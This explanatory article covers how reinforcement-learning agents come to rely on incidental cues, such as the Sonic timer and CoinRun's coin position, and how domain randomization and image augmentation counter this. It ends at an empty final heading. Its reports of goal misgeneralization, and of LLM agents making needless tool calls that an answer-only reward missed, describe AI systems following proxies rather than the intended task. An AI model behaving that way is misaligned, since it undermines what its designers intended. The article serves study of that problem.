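# Domain randomization and image augmentation as defences against incidental cues in reinforcement learning

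## How an agent comes to depend on an incidental cue

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program called an agent acts in an environment, often a game or a simulated robot workshop, and receives a reward, which is a numerical score for how well it is doing. Training adjusts the agent to collect more reward. Sometimes the agent learns to follow a feature that merely accompanied success in training, such as a background, a colour or the usual place of the goal. An agent that depends on such a feature, called an incidental cue, can fail once the cue no longer goes with the task. The two common defences vary features during training. Domain randomization changes the simulator, and image augmentation changes the pictures the agent learns from.

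### The clock in Sonic

A well-documented case comes from the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) used three Sonic games to test whether agents can carry skills from one set of levels to another. The agent sees the screen, and its reward grows with the distance it covers to the right, up to 9,000 at the end of a level, plus a bonus for speed. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 of these levels until they reached a reward of 5,000, then tested them on 11 unseen levels. They also drew saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the timer in the top-left corner, along with clouds and other scenery.

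A clock is useful in a game that plays out almost the same way every time, because the elapsed time is a good guide to where Sonic is and when he has to jump. Song and colleagues suggest that the scenery is useful for a similar reason, since the background in a side-scrolling game slides backwards as the character moves forwards and so also shows how far the character has gone.

Saliency maps alone are weak evidence of what an agent relies on. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about agents that researchers had drawn from these maps, and found more direct experimental support for only three. They also tested the popular claim that agents playing Breakout learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the wall of bricks. When they mirrored the bricks, the highlighted area of the saliency map did not move with the tunnel.

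Song and colleagues trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it reached a training reward of 5,000. This shows that the cue was enough to earn that reward, but not that an agent seeing the whole screen used it. They also covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. Reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another, where the standard deviation between runs was 40. This is stronger evidence that agents seeing the whole screen used the scoreboard, because hiding a feature they ignored should not have helped.

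Still, the gain was only about 10%, and the masked agents remained far below their training score, although the two scores are not strictly comparable because the test runs began from a range of starting positions. The clock probably caused a modest part of the failure, and the clouds stayed visible throughout.

A player can collect a lot of reward in this game without looking at the screen. Nichol and colleagues showed this with a simple script that tries out moves and replays the button sequences that have earned the most. It averaged 1,904 on the test levels, while PPO, a standard learning algorithm, averaged 1,489 when trained from scratch on each of those levels. The script did this even though the benchmark randomly delays button presses to hinder memorized play.

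### The parts of a reinforcement learner

An agent's policy is the rule by which it acts: given what it perceives, the policy assigns a probability to each possible action. What it perceives is the observation, for instance a screen image. The observation differs from the state, the full condition of the environment, which the image may show only in part or bury under irrelevant detail. An episode is one run from a starting point to an ending, which in Sonic is roughly one life. The return is the total reward from a run, usually with later rewards counted for less:

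return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

A level is one concrete setting of an environment, such as a particular maze with a particular goal position. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) treat a level as a "context", a random seed or list of parameters that stays constant within an episode and can change between episodes. The context can affect the starting state, how the environment responds to actions, what the agent sees and what earns reward. The agent is trained on one set of contexts and tested on another.

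Many agents have two parts. The actor is the policy itself, the part that chooses actions. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come. The two meet in a quantity called the advantage, which Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, writes as

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the average return from that state, which the critic estimates. If an action leads to a higher return than the critic estimated, the update makes the actor more likely to repeat it. The formula has no term for the reason behind the action, so an agent that jumped because it saw a pit and an agent that jumped because the clock read 0:14 get the same credit for the same jump. The critic can also learn to rely on the clock, since the time predicts well how much reward remains.

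### Why reward alone cannot separate the cue from the task

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) uses the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. The task is to reach the cheese, and going to the corner is a proxy for it. The paper calls a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the task. When the cheese is in the corner, a mouse that seeks the corner gets as much reward as one that seeks the cheese, so training does not correct it. In a distinguishing level, such as a maze with the cheese at the bottom right, following the cue and doing the task lead to different behaviour. If training contains no such levels, more of the same training does not correct the mouse's reliance on the corner.

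Song and colleagues put the same point into algebra. They write an observation as

observation = h( f(s), g_θ(s) )

where s is the state. The function f produces the features that mean the same thing in every level, such as the avatar, monsters and items. The function g_θ produces features whose form depends on the particular level θ, such as background and texture, and h combines the two into one picture. Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the second kind as "purely decorative". Decorative features can nonetheless carry a great deal of information about the state. Within one level, the position of a cloud may locate Sonic as precisely as the ground under him does.

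In a simple linear version one can see exactly what goes wrong. Suppose the best action is a fixed linear function of the state, Ps. The agent does not see s. It sees two encodings of it side by side: Cs, where the matrix C is the same in all levels, and Gs, where G belongs to this level only. Multiplying by the transposes Cᵀ and Gᵀ undoes the encodings. Now let the policy put weight α on the first encoding and 1 − α on the second:

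action = α · PCᵀ(Cs) + (1 − α) · PGᵀ(Gs) = αPs + (1 − α)Ps = Ps

The action is right for every value of α, so with a single training level, infinitely many policies have exactly the same return. The policy ignores the decoration at α = 1 and relies on it entirely at α = 0. In a new level, G is replaced by a new matrix G′, and the second term becomes PGᵀ(G′s), which is generally wrong. Every policy that relied on the decoration then fails to some degree, and training scores could not have identified those policies.

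Something other than reward must then determine which of the tied policies the agent learns. Song and colleagues show that in a one-step version of this problem, gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights, cannot remove the decorative component, so some dependence on it remains. In longer problems, the loss on new levels grew roughly with the square root of the number of decorative dimensions. It shrank when they added linear layers, even though these did not expand the range of policies the network could represent. The network's design therefore affects how much an agent relies on a cue, and a designer who monitors only the training return will not notice this effect.

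### Where cues come from

The origin of a cue matters because it largely decides which defence can reach it.

- Fixed appearance: a wall texture, a kind of lighting or an object colour that accompanied every success in training.
- Signals of progress: timers, scores and scrolling scenery, which change in step with the agent's advance.
- The usual place of the goal: in the platform game CoinRun, agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end generally ignore a moved coin and run to the end, a case of goal misgeneralization (competent pursuit of the wrong goal) from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021).
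- Constants of the simulated physics: friction, for example, that never changes, so that a push of one exact strength always works.
- The agent's own habits: an agent that always takes the same route can let its location stand in for something it ought to remember, which Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call policy confounding.

These groups overlap. For example, Suau and colleagues count the Sonic timer among the habits, because a time on the clock corresponds to a place in the level only while the agent keeps playing the same way.

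The physical constants also fit the list a little awkwardly. Most of the items are nuisance features, which can change without changing the correct behaviour, so an agent does well to ignore them. But an agent has to cope with a change in friction, because the correct push on a slippery floor may well be a softer one. The constants also differ from spurious correlations. A spurious correlation is a statistical link between an incidental cue and reward that holds in training and can fail elsewhere. A quantity that never varies has no correlation with anything, and it becomes a problem because the agent never encountered other values in training.

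### Changing the world and changing the picture

Domain randomization varies the simulator's appearance or physics at random, usually for each training episode. In the terms of Kirk and colleagues, it creates a training set with more than one context and samples from it at random. Suppose the randomization moves the cheese. If the mouse runs to the corner out of habit, it finds nothing there. The critic had predicted a reward, so the advantage is negative and the update makes that run less likely. If the mouse happens to turn towards the cheese, the advantage is positive and the update makes that turn more likely. Randomization has produced a distinguishing level, where ordinary reward trains the mouse to go to the cheese rather than the corner.

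Image augmentation crops, recolours, blurs or otherwise transforms the agent's stored observations before the learning update, without changing the environment. Kirk and colleagues describe the altered images either as extra training data or as a way to force the network to give the same output for different versions of one scene. In either case, the method assumes that the same action should earn the same reward for an image and its altered copy, as Bertoin and Rachelson spell out.

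Image augmentation assumes that the recorded actions and rewards still fit a frame after it has been edited. That is reasonable when the edit turns a blue sky green, but not when it moves the goal. If someone paints the cheese into the bottom-right corner of a recorded frame, the record still contains a run to the top left followed by a reward, so the agent would learn to run to the top left when it sees cheese at the bottom right. Image augmentation also can't vary friction, because editing a frame can't show how the agent would have skidded on ice.

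Augmentation can disrupt cues of appearance and black out a timer, but it cannot separate a goal from its usual place or reduce a policy's dependence on one value of friction. Randomization can do both, and it can also take an agent off its usual paths by varying where episodes start. It needs a simulator that exposes the relevant setting, and a person or an automatic procedure has to choose to vary it. Augmentation needs only the images, so it can also work on footage from a real camera.

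Domain randomization and image augmentation are most alike when both alter colours and textures, and they can then produce nearly identical pictures. They differ in which picture the agent acts on. Under randomization, the agent acts on the altered picture and loses reward if that picture misleads it. With augmentation, it acts on the original, and the altered version is used only afterwards, in the update.

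### Coping with a changed scene is not the same as ignoring the cue

Researchers commonly measure generalization by the gap between an agent's average return on training levels and its average return on test levels. As Kirk and colleagues point out, a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero, so a small gap does not prove that a policy is good. A small gap and a high test score together show that the agent is robust to whatever changed between the two sets, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it relies on a cue.

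A CoinRun agent that runs to the right-hand end will still earn full reward after the walls are repainted, as long as it copes with the new colours and the coin stays where it was. It is robust to the new scene but depends entirely on the coin's usual place. Conversely, an agent that is looking for the coin may fail under new lighting because it no longer recognizes one. A test for reliance therefore has to change only the cue while holding the task constant, or put the cue and the task in conflict to see which one the agent follows.

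Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, built such a test for agents based on large language models, where the cue is a piece of text. Their training set had 500 factual questions, for which web search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which running Python code is useful. In each training run, they attached an irrelevant tag to all the questions of one kind. After training, they posed every test question twice, once with the tag and once without.

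One of the tags, which imitated a label from a web index, had accompanied the factual questions. Adding it to mathematics problems from the training source raised the rate of web searches from 2.7% to 22.6%, while accuracy barely changed, from 54.0% to 53.4%. On a second set of mathematics problems, the search rate rose from 0.9% to 40.1% and accuracy fell from 84.4% to 83.0%. Measuring accuracy alone would therefore have missed most of the tag's effect. The agent could search, discard the result and still answer correctly, and the training reward, which scored only the final answer, did not penalize needless searches.

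The dependence did not appear in every case. Tags that suggested Python code, attached to the mathematics problems in training, led to little needless use of Python on factual questions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the agent learning to depend on a cue only for the tool it had learned to use well, since it improved steadily on the factual questions during training but barely on the mathematics. Their setting is small and synthetic, and they limit the claim to what holds "across the conditions we test".

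## Domain randomization: varying the simulator's appearance and physics

Domain randomization repeatedly and randomly varies a simulator's settings during training, such as the colour of the walls, the position of the lamps and the mass of each object. Roboticists mostly adopted it to narrow the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation acts in the real world. This gap overlaps with the problem of incidental cues, because a policy that depends on a quirk of the simulator fails where that quirk is absent.

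### The procedure

Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, set out the simplest version, in which every value within a range is equally likely:

1. Choose the settings to vary.
2. Choose a lowest and a highest value for each one.
3. At the start of an episode, draw each setting at random between its limits and build the environment from the result.
4. Run the agent in that environment and store what happens.
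5. Update the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, then go back to step 3.

The policy that this procedure looks for is the one with the best average return over all the draws. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of learning for robots, writes the objective in essentially this form:

maximize over w: E_{ξ∼p} [ J(π_w ; ξ) ]

Here w stands for the policy's weights, ξ for one complete list of settings, and p for the distribution that ξ is drawn from. J(π_w ; ξ) is the policy's expected return in the environment with those settings, and E_{ξ∼p} is the average over draws of ξ from p.

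The objective averages return over the randomized settings, so how often each setting is drawn matters as well as the range. If following a cue fails in only one draw out of a hundred, a policy that follows it still gets its full return in the other ninety-nine, and training does little to correct it.

Mehta and colleagues allow the random draw to alter anything about the environment except the reward function and the discounting of later rewards. Wellmer and Kwok (2021), in *Dropout's Dream Land*, add that the draw must not fundamentally change the task. They encountered this limit with a simulator that was a neural network trained to predict what happens next in a game. The network had no settings for friction or colour, so they switched off random parts of it, and each combination produced a slightly different game. Unless the network has also learned to predict with random parts switched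 off, the altered versions stop representing the same task.

Designers can randomize different properties at different times. *ADEPT* (2026), a method for training dexterous robots, resamples the physics at the start of each episode, the appearance for each camera image and the sensor noise at every control step. The timing affects what an agent can learn, because the agent has time to infer a value that stays fixed for a whole episode but not noise that changes at every step.

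### Varying appearance

*Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) divides domain randomization into visual randomization, which changes lighting, textures and backgrounds, and dynamics randomization, which changes physical properties such as mass and friction. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) used visual randomization to train a neural network to locate an object on a table from a single webcam picture.

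This network was an object detector trained by supervised learning, not reinforcement learning. Each simulated image was labelled with the object's true coordinates, and training reduced the error in the network's predictions. For grasping, standard motion-planning software used the predicted position to plan the robot's movement.

For each training picture, Tobin and colleagues varied:

- the position and texture of every object on the table, and the number and shape of the distractors, which are irrelevant objects (up to ten per scene)
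- the textures of the table, floor, background and robot
- the number of lights, and their position, direction and shine
- the camera's position, angle and field of view
- the type and amount of noise in the image

Each texture was a single random colour, a gradient between two random colours, or a checkerboard of two random colours. None resembled a real material, and the renderer was not designed to produce realistic images.

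The target's texture came from the same random process as every other object's and changed from picture to picture, so colour carried no information about which object was the target. Only size and shape distinguished the target, so the detector had to learn those. With a fixed set of scenes, the detector could have learned to look for a red object instead.

Tobin and colleagues tested the detectors on 480 real pictures of eight geometric objects, some alone, some among distractors and some partly hidden. The average error was about 1.5 cm at camera distances of up to roughly a metre. This was accurate enough for a robot to pick up the target in 38 of 40 attempts, many in heavy clutter. The error on simulated pictures was only 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so randomization had not closed the gap between simulated and real pictures. *Domain Randomization for Active Pose Estimation* (2019) later brought the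 error below 0.6 cm by adding interaction with the objects in the scene.

With 10,000 training images, accuracy on real images fell sharply when the scenes used fewer than 1,000 different textures.

When Tobin and colleagues left distractor objects out of training, the detector's error on real pictures with distractors rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm, while its error on pictures of the target alone rose only from 1.3 to 1.5 cm. A likely explanation is that the detector had learned to find whatever was on the table, which works if the table never holds anything else. That training run also varied colours, lights and camera angles, but this didn't help because the target was still the only object in every picture.

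Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, had already used randomized images to train a controller by reward, in their case to fly a drone along corridors using one ordinary camera. They varied the wall textures, lights and furniture in simulated hallways. The controller divided the camera image into a 41 by 41 grid, with each cell representing flight in that direction, and estimated the return for each cell. The reward increased with the drone's distance from obstacles, up to a limit, and was zero in a collision. The simulator could return to any earlier moment, so they could try every direction from the same spot and record each outcome.

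In real corridors, the drone had six collisions over 164 metres in one university building and four over 55 metres in another. A simpler network, trained only to predict whether the next metre was free, had 13 collisions in the first building and seven in the second over nearly the same distances. Both networks had trained on randomized scenes, so this comparison measures the benefit of reinforcement learning rather than that of randomization.

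The evidence for randomization comes from a side experiment on the simpler prediction task, with 620 real images. A network trained on nine hallways with random textures and lights did better than one trained on the same hallways with fixed textures and lights. It also did better than a network trained on a realistic reconstruction of a corridor in one of the test buildings, though this comparison is looser because the corridor's shape differed too. These results are good evidence that varied images help a network detect free space in a new building, but less direct evidence about a controller trained by reward.

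### Varying physics

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, ran the missing comparison on a real robot, for physics instead of appearance. They trained a robot arm in simulation to push a puck across a table to a target, then ran the policy on the real arm with no further training. The policy received measurements of the arm and the puck, not pictures, so appearance played no part. They varied 95 settings in all, including these:

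| Setting | Range in training |
| --- | --- |
| Mass of each arm segment | 0.25 to 4 times the default |
| Damping of each joint | 0.2 to 20 times the default |
| Mass of the puck | 0.1 to 0.4 kg (the real one weighed about 0.2 kg) |
| Friction of the puck | 0.1 to 5 |
| Height of the table | 0.73 to 0.77 m |
| Strength of the controller's corrections | 0.5 to 2 times the default |

These values stayed fixed within an episode. The time between actions and the noise in the measurements varied at every step.

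Someone who doesn't know how slippery a table is can find out by giving the puck a push and watching it slide. To do the same, a policy has to remember the push. Peng and colleagues therefore used an LSTM, a type of neural network with an internal memory that it updates at each step:

action = π( s_t, z_t, g )

where s_t is the current state, g is the target, and z_t is the memory, a learned summary of earlier states and actions. During training, the critic also received the true friction, masses and so on. The policy never did, since nobody could supply those numbers on the real robot.

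They compared this policy with three others that had no internal memory:

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory, randomized physics | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Last eight states and actions as extra input, randomized physics | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| No memory, randomized physics | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No memory, fixed physics | 51% | 0% | 10 |

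The simulated tests used randomized physics for all four. The difference between no success and 67% is too large to attribute to chance, even with so few attempts. The advantage of memory is less certain, because 12 attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate.

Peng and colleagues also tested the full method with some settings held constant in training. Success on the real arm fell from 89% to 48% with a single value for puck friction, to 29% with a fixed time between actions, and to 25% without measurement noise. These policies depended on constants of the simulated physics, even though most other settings still varied.

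### Features to ignore and features to infer

Texture and friction enter the training objective in the same way, although an agent benefits from ignoring texture and has to cope with changes in friction. A policy that ignores colour can be optimal for every sampled colour, so averaging over colours need not reduce its performance.

With friction, no single action suits every draw. Suppose the arm flicks the puck once and lets it slide. To make it stop at distance d, the arm has to launch it at speed

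v = √(2μgd)

where μ is the friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Between the lowest and highest friction that Peng and colleagues used, μ grows by a factor of 50, so the right speed grows by a factor of about seven. A policy that always flicks at the same speed will miss nearly everywhere in that range. A policy that has already seen the puck slide can infer the friction and choose its speed accordingly.

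The real task was more forgiving than a single flick because the arm could track the puck and correct its push along the way. A policy could therefore also push cautiously, in a way that works tolerably at any friction, without identifying the friction. When Peng and colleagues stuck a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, which made it slide more easily, the policy with memory still succeeded 91% of the time. That success rate alone doesn't show whether the policy inferred the friction or pushed cautiously.

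This distinction also changes how to test an agent. A good policy should behave the same when only the texture changes but differently when only the friction changes, so a test for unchanged behaviour would wrongly fail it in the second case. It also affects what data to store. *Physical AI* advises recording what an adaptive policy had inferred with each action, because the right action for a heavy load becomes a wrong example if the record omits the load.

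Designers also need to sample appearance and physics independently. If every slippery floor in the simulator is white, whiteness predicts low friction, and an agent can learn to slow down on white floors. That inference is sensible if white floors are also slippery where the agent will work, but otherwise the agent is relying on an incidental cue.

### Setting the ranges by hand

Many projects still choose the ranges by judgement. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 920 lighting conditions and 957 textures, with ranges chosen to cover most plausible values and tuned very little. The project also measured the real camera's position and varied the simulated camera only slightly around it. It is reasonable to measure whatever is easy to measure and vary the rest widely.

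A range that is too narrow may exclude real-world conditions, but a very wide one can also cause problems. *HORIZON* (2026) notes that wider variation in physics does not always help four-legged robots to walk, and *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that large ranges can make training break down. In the latter project, the ranges widen gradually on a fixed schedule once the agent reaches a certain success rate.

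### Widening the ranges as the agent succeeds

Automatic domain randomization sets how far each range extends based on the agent's performance. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to train the policy and the vision system for OpenAI's robot hand. Policy training begins with a single environment whose settings match measurements of the real robot, so every range starts with zero width.

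Suppose the range for friction currently runs from 0.8 to 1.2. From time to time, the algorithm picks one setting and one end of its range, say the upper end for friction. It fixes friction at 1.2, draws all the other settings from their current ranges, and runs the policy. After enough of these runs, it averages the number of successes. If the average reaches an upper threshold, the limit moves out by a small fixed step Δ, to 1.2 + Δ. If the average is at or below a lower threshold, the limit moves in to 1.2 − Δ. Otherwise, it stays at 1.2. The two ends of each range move separately, so the friction range might extend far upwards and hardly at all downwards.

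Akkaya and colleagues track the overall breadth with one number, which they call entropy:

entropy = (1/d) · Σ log( highᵢ − lowᵢ )

where d is the number of settings and the sum runs over all of them. It rises as the ranges widen.

One benefit is that the agent solves an easy version of the problem before it meets harder ones. Another is that nobody has to guess dozens of interacting ranges. Akkaya and colleagues also hypothesized that a network with memory, trained on a very broad distribution of environments, may learn a general way of adjusting to whichever one it is in, because its limited size prevents it from storing a separate solution for each.

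The method is still in use. *ADEPT* widens the ranges of its physical parameters when the success rate passes a threshold, and *HORIZON* can also return to an earlier saved policy when widening the ranges goes badly.

However, a person still has to write the list of settings. If the position of the cheese is not on the list, the algorithm can keep widening the ranges of colours and friction while the mouse from the previous section keeps running to the corner. Because the mouse succeeds every time, the algorithm widens the ranges further.

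Ranges can also come from real-world data. *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) distinguishes curricula like this one from methods that use real data to adjust the simulation during training. Those methods need access to the real system, and Mehta and colleagues warn that they can overfit to it.

### Seeking the settings that the agent finds hard

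Mehta and colleagues' active domain randomization keeps the range of values fixed and changes how often each value is sampled. (Papers abbreviate both this and automatic domain randomization to ADR, although the methods are different.) Its starting point was an experiment in which agents had to land a simulated spacecraft softly. Main engine strength ranged from 8 to 20, and weak engines made landing harder. Agents trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better across the whole range than agents trained uniformly on all of it.

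That experiment relied on knowing which settings were hard. To find them automatically, Mehta and colleagues train a second set of policies, the samplers, to propose settings. The agent runs once in each proposed environment and once in a reference environment with default settings. Another network, the discriminator, predicts which environment the recorded experience came from. A sampler earns more reward when the discriminator can easily identify its proposed environment, because this suggests that the agent behaves differently there than in the reference environment. The agent trains only on the proposed environments, with the task's usual reward.

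In the landing task, the samplers drew engine strengths almost uniformly for the first 650,000 steps. They then concentrated on strong engines, where the agent was doing poorly, and moved to weak ones once the agent improved. Mehta and colleagues also tried the method on two real robot arms, changing motor strength in one case and puck friction in the other. The resulting policies did at least as well as those trained with uniform sampling, and their results were more consistent.

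The search for hard settings can go wrong if some are impossible. When the range for engine strength started at 6 instead of 8, the samplers concentrated on engines too weak to land safely, and the agent learned degenerate behaviour. Mehta and colleagues had to correct the range by hand.

The discriminator's score is also only a proxy for difficulty. It is based on single transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state. A lander with a weak engine falls differently however well the agent flies it, so it can get a high score without being difficult. The opposite error, a low score for a level the agent gets wrong, would matter more for incidental cues. A mouse that runs to an empty corner moves just as it does when the cheese is there, so a discriminator given only those movements would give the maze a low score, even though the mouse needs that distinguishing level in training.

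## Image augmentation: altering what the agent sees during learning

Image augmentation alters the agent's stored pictures each time the training program draws a small batch of records for a learning update. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes augmentation as a way of learning invariances, meaning that the network learns to give the same output when only the colours or the camera position change.

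### The main transformations

*A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen, 2024) divides transformations into photometric ones, which change colour and light but leave everything in its place, and geometric ones, which move or turn the picture but keep its colours.

A random crop cuts a smaller picture out of a larger one at a random position. In *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020) crop frames of 100 by 100 pixels to 84 by 84, which allows 289 positions. A random shift moves the picture less. In *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020) pad the frame with four pixels on each side and then randomly crop it back to its original size, so the picture moves by at most four pixels in any direction. Both transformations make an object's exact position in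 the frame less informative, but they don't change where objects are relative to each other. In the maze example, a shift moves the mouse, the walls and the cheese together, so the cheese stays in the maze's top-left corner.

Colour jitter converts the picture to hue, saturation and brightness values, then adds random noise to them. This makes exact colours uninformative, so an agent can no longer depend on the walls being a particular blue.

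Random convolution, which Laskin and colleagues credit to a 2019 paper by Kimin Lee and others, passes the picture through a single network layer with random weights. The layer replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the colour values of that pixel and its neighbours. If neighbours are ignored, the new red value might be 0.2 times the old red plus 0.7 times the old green plus 0.1 times the old blue, with other weights for the new green and blue. This disrupts colours and fine textures but mostly preserves outlines. The layer uses the same weights across the whole picture, so two walls that matched still match afterwards.

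The timer in Sonic would probably stay readable after a random convolution, so an agent could still use it. Cutout, which places a small black rectangle at a random position, would sometimes hide the timer.

Random overlay blends the frame with an unrelated picture, such as a photograph:

new pixel = (1 − α) · original pixel + α · overlay pixel

Here α is a number between 0 and 1, and Almuzairee and colleagues use 0.5. If a pixel on a red wall has red, green and blue values of (200, 40, 40), and the pixel at the same position in a photograph of the sky has values of (100, 160, 240), the blend is (150, 100, 140), a greyish purple. If the next photograph has a leaf there, with values of (40, 100, 30), the same pixel becomes (120, 70, 35), which is brown. The wall's colour now changes with the photograph, so it is a poor guide for the agent. The photograph also adds shapes unrelated to the game,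 so the agent can't depend on the background being plain.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* that how well an agent generalizes depends heavily on which transformation it trained with. They therefore choose between random convolution and random overlay with equal probability.

Many agents receive their last few frames together as a stack so that they can see how fast things are moving. Laskin and colleagues apply the same random change to every frame in a stack. If they shifted one frame three pixels to the right and the next frame two pixels to the left, a motionless ball would seem to jump five pixels.

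### Where altered pictures can enter an update

Each stored record contains an observation o, an action a, a reward r and the next observation o′. Many algorithms train the critic to bring its estimate Q(o, a) closer to a target:

y = r + γ Q̄(o′, a′)

Here a′ is an action that the current policy would choose on seeing o′, and Q̄ is a copy of the critic that changes more slowly. The critic learns by reducing the squared error (Q(o, a) − y)². The actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. (Soft actor-critic, the algorithm that much of this work builds on, also encourages some randomness in the policy. The formulas here leave that term out.)

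The critic's training target is the main difference between augmentation in reinforcement learning and in ordinary image classification. A photograph of a cat keeps its label when someone recolours it, but the critic computes its own target from an image, so altering that image can change the target too.

Five algorithms put altered pictures in different places:

| Algorithm | Actor's input | Critic's estimate | Target |
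| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAD | altered | altered | altered |
| DrQ | altered | average over altered copies | average over altered copies |
| SVEA | clean | clean and altered | clean |
| SADA | clean and altered | clean and altered | clean |
| DrAC | clean, with a separate penalty | clean, with a separate penalty | clean |

### RAD and DrQ: altering every picture

RAD, the method of Laskin and colleagues, alters every picture in the batch and leaves the rest of the learning algorithm as it was. Write f(o, ν) for the observation o after a transformation with random settings ν, such as the size and direction of a shift. The critic's loss becomes

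( Q( f(o, ν), a ) − [ r + γ Q̄( f(o′, ν′), a′ ) ] )²

and the actor trains on altered pictures as well. If the walls are blue in every training level and the program recolours them in every batch, their colour no longer helps the critic to predict the return. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024) uses RAD in this way with grayscale and with shuffled colour channels. It draws the transformation separately for each record, so two frames from the same episode can end up with different colours.

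DrQ, which stands for data-regularized Q, averages over several altered copies. Kostrikov and colleagues use K copies of the next picture for the target and M copies of the current picture for the estimate:

y = r + γ · (1/K) Σₖ Q̄( f(o′, ν′ₖ), a′ₖ )

loss = (1/M) Σₘ ( Q( f(o, νₘ), a ) − y )²

With one copy of each, DrQ differs from RAD only in the choice of transformation and some training settings. Kostrikov and colleagues used two copies of each in most of their experiments.

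Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and the critic gives two shifted copies of the next frame values of 8 and 9. A target computed from one copy would be 8.92 or 9.91, depending on which shift was drawn. Averaging the two gives 9.415. Training then moves the critic's values for both shifted copies of the current frame towards 9.415, and so towards each other.

Averaging makes the target steadier, but it can't correct an error that the copies share. Two copies that differ by a few pixels look almost the same, so if the critic relies on a cloud, the cloud will appear in both. Kostrikov and colleagues designed DrQ mainly to improve sample efficiency in a single environment, not to remove such cues.

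DrQ also compares pictures only through the value of the action that the agent actually took. An actor has to choose between actions, so Lerman and Bi (2025), in *rQdia*, an unfinished preprint, add a penalty that covers many actions:

penalty = (1/n) Σᵢ ( Q(o, aᵢ) − Q(f(o), aᵢ) )²

The actions aᵢ come from other records in the batch. The penalty is zero only if the critic gives each action the same value on the altered picture as on the clean one.

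### SVEA: keeping the target clean

Overlaying a photograph on the frame can change the critic's output far more than shifting the frame by four pixels. Suppose the clean next frame has a value of 8.5, but the critic outputs 3 with one photograph and 12 with another. With the same reward and discount as before, the target is 3.97 in the first case and 12.88 in the second, although nothing in the game has changed. Later targets come from a copy of this critic, so its errors can feed back into its training.

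SVEA, the method from *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (2021), avoids this by computing the target from the clean picture. The critic then has to reach that target from both versions of the current picture:

y = r + γ Q̄(o′, a′)

critic loss = ½ ( Q(o, a) − y )² + ½ ( Q(f(o), a) − y )²

The actor trains only on clean pictures, but it can still benefit from augmentation because it shares an encoder with the critic. The encoder is the part of the network that turns a picture into a list of features, and only the critic's loss changes it. If the encoder learns to produce the same features with and without the photograph, the actor receives the same features in both cases.

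SVEA builds on DrQ and keeps its small random shift, so "clean" here means only that a picture lacks the stronger transformation.

### SADA: training the actor on altered pictures too

Almuzairee and colleagues point out two gaps in SVEA's reasoning, one of which concerns geometric transformations. The encoder is a convolutional network whose features depend on where things are in the picture, so rotating the picture changes the features even after training. An actor trained only on upright pictures has never received those changed features.

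The other gap also affects changes of colour. SVEA's loss requires only that the critic's final output stay the same. The critic's own layers, which come after the encoder, may learn to correct for the altered colours. The actor doesn't have those layers, so it doesn't benefit from the correction.

Their method, SADA, keeps SVEA's critic loss and changes the actor's:

actor loss = −½ Q( o, π(o) ) − ½ Q( o, π(f(o)) )

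Here π(o) is the action the actor chooses on seeing o. In the second term, the actor chooses an action from the altered frame and the critic evaluates that action from the clean one. Suppose an overlaid photograph makes the actor brake when it should accelerate. The critic, which receives the clean frame, gives braking a low value, so the update makes the actor less likely to brake when it sees the photograph. If the critic received the altered frame instead, the photograph might have distorted its estimate as well.

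Almuzairee and colleagues tested these choices on simulated control tasks. Altering every input to the actor's update, including the picture that the critic judges from, made the trained agents less robust. Altering every input to the critic's update, including the target, harmed them more. When the critic received no strongly altered pictures, the agents still coped well with rotations and shifts but much less well with new colours and video backgrounds. The training transformations included rotations and shifts like those in the tests, so these results don't show how the agents would cope with an unforeseen change.

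### Why naive augmentation biases a policy gradient

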